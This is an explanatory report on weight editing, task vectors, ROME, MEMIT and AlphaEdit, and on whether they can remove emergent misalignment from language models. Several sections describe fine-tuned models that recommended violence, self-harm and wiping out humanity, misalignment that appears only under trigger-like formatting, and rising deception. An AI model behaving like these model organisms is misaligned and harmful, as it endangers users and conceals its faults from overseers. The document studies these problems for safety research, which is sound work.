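# Can weight editing and task arithmetic find and remove unwanted behaviour in language models?

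## Weight edits, task vectors and emergent misalignment explained

Weight editing changes a trained neural network's behaviour by directly calculating new values for its weights, the numbers set during training. Task arithmetic is a form of weight editing that treats the difference between the weights of two versions of a model as a vector, which researchers can scale, add or subtract. Researchers have tried these methods on language models that picked up unwanted behaviour during training, hoping to remove it without changing anything else.

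One target of this work is emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Anyone with the model's weights from before and after the extra training can compute exactly how they changed, but separating the harmful part of the change from the rest is much harder.

### What fine-tuning changes

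A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activation. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream, as *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes.

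Much of the computation inside the blocks is multiplication by weight matrices. A matrix W turns an input activation x into an output h = Wx, where each number in h is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The activations change with the prompt, but the weights stay fixed until someone trains or edits the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It changes the entries of a weight matrix W by small amounts, and the weight difference ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one. For a given input x, the fine-tuned matrix produces the old output Wx plus an extra term ΔWx. Subtracting ΔW from the matrix removes that term. But halving ΔW throughout a model need not halve a behaviour, because a change in an early layer alters the inputs to every later one, and there are non-linear functions between the matrices.

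Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the weight difference:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions that the update can use. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They also pointed out that a user can add BA to the weights for deployment and later subtract it to recover W₀.

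### Task vectors and negation

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, extended the weight difference from one matrix to a whole model. Writing θ for all of a model's weights in one long list, they defined the task vector as

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_before

Subtracting a scaled task vector, an operation they called negation, gives the edited model

θ' = θ − λτ

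where λ sets how much to subtract. Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

The result depends on which model θ stands for. If θ is the fine-tuned model itself, λ = 1 restores the earlier model exactly. This requires no knowledge of where the unwanted behaviour sits, but it also removes everything useful that the model learned from fine-tuning. A λ between 0 and 1 moves the weights only part of the way back. Ilharco and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of a pre-trained model to perform the task they wanted to erase, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original pre-trained model, which moved its weights in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning.

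"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested negation on CLIP, a family of image classifiers. In the largest model, negation cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on the control task, a general image-recognition benchmark called ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The degree to which an edit leaves everything except its target unchanged is called locality. A random vector with the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%, so the task vector's direction mattered as well as its size. Training the model to get the target tasks wrong lowered accuracy on them to 3.9%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. The paper also used negation to make the text model GPT-2 less toxic.

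Arithmetic of this kind requires models with a common origin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of methods for combining fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, explains why. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and rearranging the matrices on either side to match, doesn't change the function a network computes. A network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)^L equivalent sets of weights, and entry 500 of a matrix in one network has no relation to entry 500 in another that was trained independently. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint keep its ordering, so their entries correspond and the differences between them are meaningful.

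### Ranking and removing directions

Subtracting a whole task vector is a blunt edit. A finer one takes out only some directions of ΔW, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to list them. It rewrites any matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂a₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along a direction a, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and produces output along a direction u. The terms come in order of size, with σ₁ the largest. Keeping only the first k terms gives the best rank-k approximation. A LoRA adapter of rank r has at most r terms.

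A 2×2 matrix can show the effect of different edits. Suppose the original matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds a ΔW with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The fine-tuned matrix then has rows (5, 1) and (1, 4). The SVD of ΔW has two terms. The larger term, with σ₁ = 4, acts on inputs along (1, 1) and has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The smaller term, with σ₂ = 2, acts on inputs along (1, −1) and has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

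| Edit to the fine-tuned matrix | Rows of the result | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1), (1, 4) | (6, 5) | (4, −3) |
| Subtract all of ΔW | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Subtract half of ΔW | (3.5, 0.5), (0.5, 2.5) | (4, 3) | (3, −2) |
| Subtract only the top singular direction | (3, −1), (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Project (1, 1) out of the whole matrix | (2, −1.5), (−2, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, −3.5) |

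Subtracting half of ΔW moves both outputs halfway back to their original values. Subtracting the top singular direction fully restores the original output for (1, 1) but leaves the output for (1, −1) unchanged. This edit is ideal if the unwanted behaviour depends on inputs like (1, 1) and a useful new skill depends on inputs like (1, −1). If it is the other way round, the edit destroys the skill and keeps the behaviour. SVD ranks directions by size, so the largest one is not necessarily the harmful one.

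The last row of the table shows projection. To project a direction v, of length one, out of a matrix, one computes

W' = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The factor vvᵀ picks out the part of the output that lies along v, and the subtraction deletes it. Applied to the whole matrix, this also deletes whatever the original model produced along v. That is why neither output in the last row matches the original model. Applying the projection to ΔW alone avoids the problem. In this example it gives the same matrix as subtracting the top singular direction, because (1, 1) happens to be both the input and the output direction of that term.

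Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used projection with several directions at once, replacing vvᵀ with a sum of such terms. They found the directions with an SVD of the differences between a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. In GPT-2 the largest direction reflected punctuation and common words like "the", so they filtered it out first. The top two remaining directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. A person had to look at the words associated with each direction to judge which directions represented toxicity.

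Projection can have some built-in locality. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) proves that if the projection acts on the input to a matrix, the matrix's output stays exactly the same for every activation at right angles to the deleted directions. The guarantee covers only those activations, so researchers have to measure whether ordinary, harmless prompts produce them.

### Activation directions and weight directions

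Researchers often find a behaviour in a model's activations before they look for it in the weights. They usually run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is an activation direction. Adding it to the residual stream while the model runs tends to strengthen the behaviour, and removing it tends to weaken it. Researchers call both operations steering.

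Some steering operations can be written as weight edits. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) derive one such edit in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. Suppose a matrix W produces an output h = Wz that goes into the residual stream. Removing the direction d from h gives h − d(dᵀh), which equals (W − ddᵀW)z, so changing the matrix once has the same effect as removing d on every run. No change to W can reproduce adding a fixed direction, because the addition does not depend on z. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats this addition as a change to the bias, a constant that a layer adds after the multiplication.

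Each term in a weight update has an output direction u and an input direction a, and the input direction determines which activations trigger it. The translation is limited because an activation direction supplies at most u. It does not identify the layer that fine-tuning changed or the inputs to which the change responds. Projecting the activation direction out of the weights deletes both old and new contributions, as in the last row of the table.

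*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small activation shifts with small weight changes in an MLP. Their effects match only to first order, when the changes are small enough that their squares are negligible. Even then, a shift before the MLP cannot reproduce the effect of changing the MLP's final matrix. The paper also shows that the two kinds of edit can express different functions. Changing an MLP's output weights does not affect what was already in the residual stream, whereas steering after the block acts on both that and the MLP's output.

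In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted activation directions connected with misalignment from one misaligned model with 14 billion weights, then translated them into weight directions in the matrices that write to the residual stream. These overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in a different set of weight directions. This is only one model, and a more sophisticated translation might do better, but the result shows that the obvious translation can fail.

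### The original emergent misalignment result

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. As Nadaf recounts, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes the user did not ask for and gives no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

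Betley and colleagues found that the same model gave misaligned answers on 20% of samples for 8 selected questions, but on only 6% for a set of 48 questions registered in advance. An edit that did nothing could therefore look successful if the model were tested on the first set before the edit and the second set after it, so before-and-after comparisons need to use the same questions.

The experiment had two controls. One used secure code in reply to the same requests. The other, the educational control, kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues concluded that insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and that the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

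Later work found that training on the educational control data can also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same wrapping, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while versions trained on educational code, which were expected to give fewer, gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

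Training on insecure code generally causes little emergent misalignment in small open models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.0% misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights after training on insecure code, against 29.2% after training on subtly wrong professional advice. Many experiments therefore use models deliberately made misaligned with bad medical, financial or sports advice. A model built to show a problem so that people can study it is called a model organism. Domingues and colleagues note that even a single rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment. The resulting weight difference has just one singular direction, which makes it a natural candidate for editing.

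Nearly all of this work uses the scoring method of the original paper. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence condition keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned. Some researchers exclude other answers too. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, also drop refusals and answers that consist of code, and compute the misalignment rate over the remaining answers.

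These exclusions matter for weight editing because a bad edit can make a model incoherent. Suppose a model gives 10 misaligned answers out of 100, and an edit turns 50 of the harmless ones into nonsense. Misaligned answers still make up 10% of the total, but they are now 20% of the coherent answers. If the nonsense replaces the 10 misaligned answers instead, the misalignment rate falls to zero and the edit appears to have worked.

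### Three questions about any edit

Any attempt to edit a behaviour out of a model's weights raises three questions. Did the researchers find the behaviour in the weights? Did they remove it or only suppress it? And what else did the edit change?

To show convincingly that they have found a behaviour in the weights, researchers need to show that a specific part of the weight difference produces it, and that deleting this part reduces the behaviour much more than deleting an equally large random part. A reduction alone is not enough, because damaging the model or restoring all the old weights would also reduce the behaviour. The CLIP experiments used a random vector as a control for this reason.

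A behaviour has been suppressed rather than removed if a trigger, a small push to the activations or brief retraining easily brings it back. In an example of suppression by training data, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to format them as Python strings. Nadaf tests for removal by measuring how strongly one must push the activations towards misalignment before it reappears. If an edit has removed the behaviour, the edited model should need a stronger push than the unedited one.

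Retraining is a harder test to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent cure for misalignment that depended heavily on answer length, a superficial feature of the data. The researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

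A behaviour can also come back while the edit stays in place. Glass and colleagues built edits into the weights of five models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. In one set of runs, fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the change in behaviour, although across all runs it reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit. The models had recovered the behaviour through changes other than reversing the edit, so checking that the edit is still in the weights can't replace testing the model again.

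Control tasks such as ImageNet show whether an edit caused general damage, and a test of the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach shows whether the edit erased that skill too. A single misalignment rate can hide a change in the kind of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed widely in which behaviours had become more common, so an edit could lower the overall rate and still make a model more deceptive.

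## Editing a single fact and measuring what else changes

Recalling a fact is one of the simplest behaviours that researchers have tried to edit. It involves a short prompt, one right answer and a clear set of neighbouring facts that should stay the same. Researchers can therefore check more easily than with emergent misalignment whether they found the behaviour, whether they removed it and what else they changed.

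Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris. The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, find the part of the network that recalls the fact and then calculate new weights for that part.

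### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing for the first step. It compares three runs of a model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save its activation at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
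3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The later layers then run as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that activation carried information about the fact.

The drop caused by the noise is the total effect, and the recovery from restoring one activation is its indirect effect:

total effect = P_clean(object) − P_corrupted(object)

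indirect effect = P_restored(object) − P_corrupted(object)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one activation then raised it to 50%, the indirect effect would be 49.9 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The total effect averaged 18.6 points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which they expected because the model is about to produce the answer there. The effect in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, was a new finding. It came mostly from the MLPs, whose outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

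In another test, Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring activations in earlier layers. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so the recovery depended on later MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

### The ROME update

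To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the activation that enters W, and the value is the output Wk. Editing a fact means choosing a key k\* that represents the subject and a value v\* that represents the new fact, then changing W so that k\* produces v\*.

ROME takes the key from the subject's last token. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject, and averages the activations that enter W at that token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the subject.

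To find the value, ROME freezes the model's weights and searches for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when the vector replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is a", so that changing the tower's location to Paris does not also change what the model describes it as.

The final step looks for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* exactly and changes the outputs for existing keys as little as possible. This problem has a direct solution:

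Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the desired output minus the current one. The matrix C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly keys from ordinary text point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Ŵk\* equals v\* because the denominator of Λ cancels. The update has rank one, with Λ as its output direction and C⁻¹k\* as its input direction.

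The same formula shows that the output for any other key k changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Suppose keys have only two entries, k\* is (1, 1), and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary text then uses the first direction much more than the second. The output for the key (1, 0) changes by 10% as much as the output for k\*, and the output for (0, 1) changes by 90% as much. Without the covariance term, both figures would be 50%. The term therefore moves the side effects towards directions that ordinary text rarely uses, but does not eliminate them.

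Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects that share the old object for which the old object is still more likely, as it should be.

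| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the new fact but corrupted many neighbouring ones, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on many paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbouring facts and paraphrases. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model described him as the inventor of a vaccine but did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

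However, ROME did not remove everything connected with the old fact. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The edit also leaves a recognisable trace in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

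### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. They put all the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and all the gaps between desired and present outputs into a matrix R. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance of existing keys multiplied by a constant. A larger constant gives more weight to preserving old associations. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new key to produce its value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error and can therefore compromise between many facts.

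MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates the target activation at layer 8. Layer 3 supplies about a sixth of the change needed to reach it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After changing each layer, MEMIT recalculates the activations, because the change alters the inputs to the next layer.

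Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. Efficacy on these facts was 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, efficacy was 21.0% and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. Plain fine-tuning did better than ROME at this scale, with 69.6% efficacy and 24.1% accuracy on unrelated facts.

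Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a projection to protect existing knowledge. They collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, then looked for its null space, which here means the input directions at right angles to all those keys. If P is the projection onto this space, then PK₀ = 0 and an update of the form ΔP leaves the protected outputs unchanged:

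(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In practice, few directions are completely unused. AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how strongly the protected keys use each direction, and treats directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as unused, so the protection is approximate. It also can't cover every direction, because the projection would delete the edit unless the edited subject's key lies partly in the null space. The keys of similar subjects may lie partly in the same directions, and AlphaEdit protects them only to the extent that the Wikipedia sample represents them.

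After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy on CounterFact, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Although AlphaEdit protects a large sample of existing keys, it did not keep neighbouring facts intact. Its neighbourhood score was 67.9%, higher than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was also high. They took this as evidence that facts are stored there. But averages can match even if tracing doesn't help predict which layer is best for editing a particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested the connection for individual facts.

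"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, the study measured the tracing effect at different layers by restoring the outputs of five adjacent MLPs at a time and taking the largest effect at any token. It then edited the fact separately at layers spread from the first to the last, the 28th. The main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the target's probability divided by the largest rise possible. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 20% to 90% scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

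At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet editing layers in that range still changed them.

Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to test how much the tracing effect improves predictions of the rewrite score once the layer is known. Their first model used only the layer, treated as a category so that scores did not have to rise or fall steadily with depth. The second model added the tracing effect and let its influence differ between layers. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

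A weakness of this result is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This is less of a problem for other experiments in the study, where success varied more. Hase and colleagues defined five editing problems and applied four methods to each: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. Their example prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

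| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone, across methods | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer, "Spain", less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
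| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Once the layer was known, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance, and that was for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. Fact forcing has little practical use, but Hase and colleagues included it because it closely resembles causal tracing. In both, the goal is to recover the true answer after noise is added to the subject. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. For fact erasure, the problem closest to removing an unwanted behaviour, tracing added almost nothing.

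They also checked whether the facts were too spread out for the choice of layer to matter. In 74 of the 652 cases, tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing predicted editing success no better in those cases. The results were similar with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

The layer where tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best one to edit. Tracing damages the input with noise and tests which activations can restore the answer, while editing leaves the input intact and changes how a weight matrix responds to it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one layer can outweigh others. For example, if several middle layers together add 10 units of evidence for Seattle over Paris, an edit that makes a different layer add 15 units for Paris changes the answer but leaves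 the original evidence in place. In this report's terms, the edit suppresses the old fact without removing it.

Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with how badly swapping a model's layers usually damages performance, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

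Tracing can still be useful despite their result. It had pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. Localisation also helped in later work that restricted edits to a circuit, the connected components that carry out a particular computation. But a successful edit at a traced location is weak evidence that the location was special unless researchers also try the same edit elsewhere.

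### Ripple effects and leakage

Even a perfectly placed edit to one fact should change other facts too. If the footballer Lionel Messi moves to a new team, his league and country of residence may also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that a model needs to add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. Later researchers also use the term for unwanted changes, for which "leakage" is a better word.

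Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from 5,000 edits, with six kinds of test. Four check for wanted consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as the brother's sibling and give the same answer when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". It should also combine the edit with facts about the new brother, such as his profession, and with facts that identify Prince, such as his founding of Paisley Park Records. The other two tests check for unwanted changes, since Prince should still have his existing siblings and the same mother. The editing methods tested usually changed the target fact but failed most of these tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt, with no change to the weights, gave the best results.

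In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. MEMIT succeeded on 99.8% of the edits, but the model correctly answered only 18.6% of questions about their logical consequences. A model edited to have a new US president could still name the previous president's wife as First Lady. When Dong and colleagues used logical rules to work out the consequences and edited those facts too, the score rose to 58.7%, though success on the original edits fell to 90.0%. They also found a flaw in RippleEdits. Some of its questions depend on a linking fact from an outside database, so a model that has that fact wrong will fail even if the edit worked.

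The results also depend on the format of the test. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked chat models questions that combined an edited fact with another fact, and let them answer freely instead of completing a sentence. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edited fact. Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) scored 3.4 before editing and 55.0 after ROME edits. Qwen3.5 (9 billion) scored 65.8 after ROME edits. The Qwen model usually worked through the facts one at a time, so it inferred consequences that the edit had not written into the weights.

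The edits still leaked into other facts about the same subject. When Ye and colleagues asked the edited model about a different property of that subject, MEMIT had made the newly inserted object more likely than the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases. For example, an edit to Pierre Curie's profession could make "medicine" a likely answer to a question about his birthplace. MEMIT's key represents the subject and not the whole question, so the update can make the model produce the new object whenever the subject appears. Ye and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 in the search for the new value. This change alone outperformed a more elaborate method designed to prevent such errors, which suggests that some reported leakage comes from poor settings.

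In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both wanted changes and leakage for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit had the highest leakage, at 71.2%, despite its protection for existing keys.

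To see why some edits did better than others, Huang and colleagues compared both rates with three properties of the surrounding facts:

- **Key proximity** measures how similar the keys of nearby facts are to the edited fact's key. Leakage rose when facts that should stay the same had similar keys, as the ROME formula would suggest. Among facts that should change, moderate similarity went with more of the wanted changes, but very high similarity could reduce them if the facts needed different new answers.
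- **Pre-trained entanglement** measures how far pre-training has tied facts together, so that a weight change for one tends to move the other. More entangled facts were more likely to change together when they should, for most methods. The link with leakage was weaker.
- **Neighbourhood sensitivity** measures how densely the facts that should stay the same are packed together. Denser neighbourhoods had more leakage, with no comparable gain in wanted changes.

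These are correlations, since Huang and colleagues did not vary the properties experimentally. They used the patterns to design their own editing method. Still, the results on key proximity indicate that when a fact that should change and one that should stay have nearly the same key, it is hard to alter only the first with a single change to the matrix.

All these tests depend on someone choosing which facts to check. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EVK-Bench to look for changes beyond the chosen facts. It adds random noise to the vectors representing the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, then feeds the same noisy input to the original and edited models. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' final activations, multiplied by 100, so an unchanged model scores 100.

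On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit had 99.6% efficacy and a neighbourhood score of 70.1%, against 78.7% for the unedited model. Its EVK-Bench score was only 67.7, compared with 87.1 on GPT-J. The benchmark therefore detects internal drift even when an edit does well on the usual prompts. It cannot show how much of this drift is harmful, because the noisy inputs do not correspond to real sentences and have no right answers. Liu and colleagues also scored the models on ordinary text prompts without fixed answers and again found drift, with AlphaEdit scoring 75.6 on GPT-2 XL. Adding their own safeguard to AlphaEdit raised both scores by only one or two points.

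### Long streams of edits

Small side effects accumulate over many edits. If each edit corrupted one in every thousand facts that were still intact, about 27% would remain after 1,300 edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes this kind of gradual decline in GPT-J. As the number of single edits grew, neighbourhood scores fell under both ROME and MEMIT, and the model forgot facts inserted earlier in the sequence. It forgot almost three times as many of these facts with ROME as with MEMIT. A single ROME edit could also suddenly damage the whole model.

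*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, September 2026) tested five existing editors on streams of 839 to 1,301 facts, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. An edit counted as successful only if the model gave exactly the requested answer. On the two Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and another editor, MEND, lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact. MEMIT, for example, succeeded on 5.6% of edits in Llama 2 and 7.9% in Llama 3.1. ROME reached about 98% efficacy on Qwen3, but it preserved no more than 20% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts.

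AlphaEdit was the strongest of the existing methods, though its weaknesses varied between models. On CounterFact, it made 98.2% of the edits in Llama 3.1, and 81.3% carried over to paraphrases. However, only 32.5% of unrelated answers stayed the same. In Llama 2, 83.8% of unrelated answers stayed the same, but only 12.9% of edits carried over to paraphrases.

Li and colleagues propose a rival method, also called ALOE, which gives each edit a learned gate that should open only for relevant inputs. ALOE achieved at least 95.5% efficacy and preserved at least 98.1% of unrelated answers in every test. However, only 21.7% to 47.2% of its edits carried over to paraphrases, because the gates often stayed closed when the wording changed. The comparison with ROME may favour ALOE, since ALOE fits all the edits in a stream together while ROME must make them one at a time.

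*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), an independent test of AlphaEdit, found a later breaking point. It closely reproduced the method's original efficacy and neighbourhood scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and results on newer model families were uneven. Long editing also weakened general language skills and changed when models refused requests, so purely factual edits can affect safety behaviour that none of them targeted.

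### From a fact to a disposition

Locate-then-edit is harder to apply to a disposition, meaning a general tendency that affects answers on many subjects. *CounterMoral* (2026) takes a step towards this by using ROME to change moral judgements. Its prompts have no named subject like the Space Needle, so the researchers took the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action, which still ties each edit to a particular phrase. They edited a default layer instead of using causal tracing to choose one.

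Emergent misalignment is not tied to any one phrase. A misaligned model may recommend violence when asked about money and give dangerous advice when asked about boredom. Adding noise to a word in either question would make the question unclear without isolating the misalignment. There is also no single object whose probability researchers could track, because a harmful answer can take many forms.

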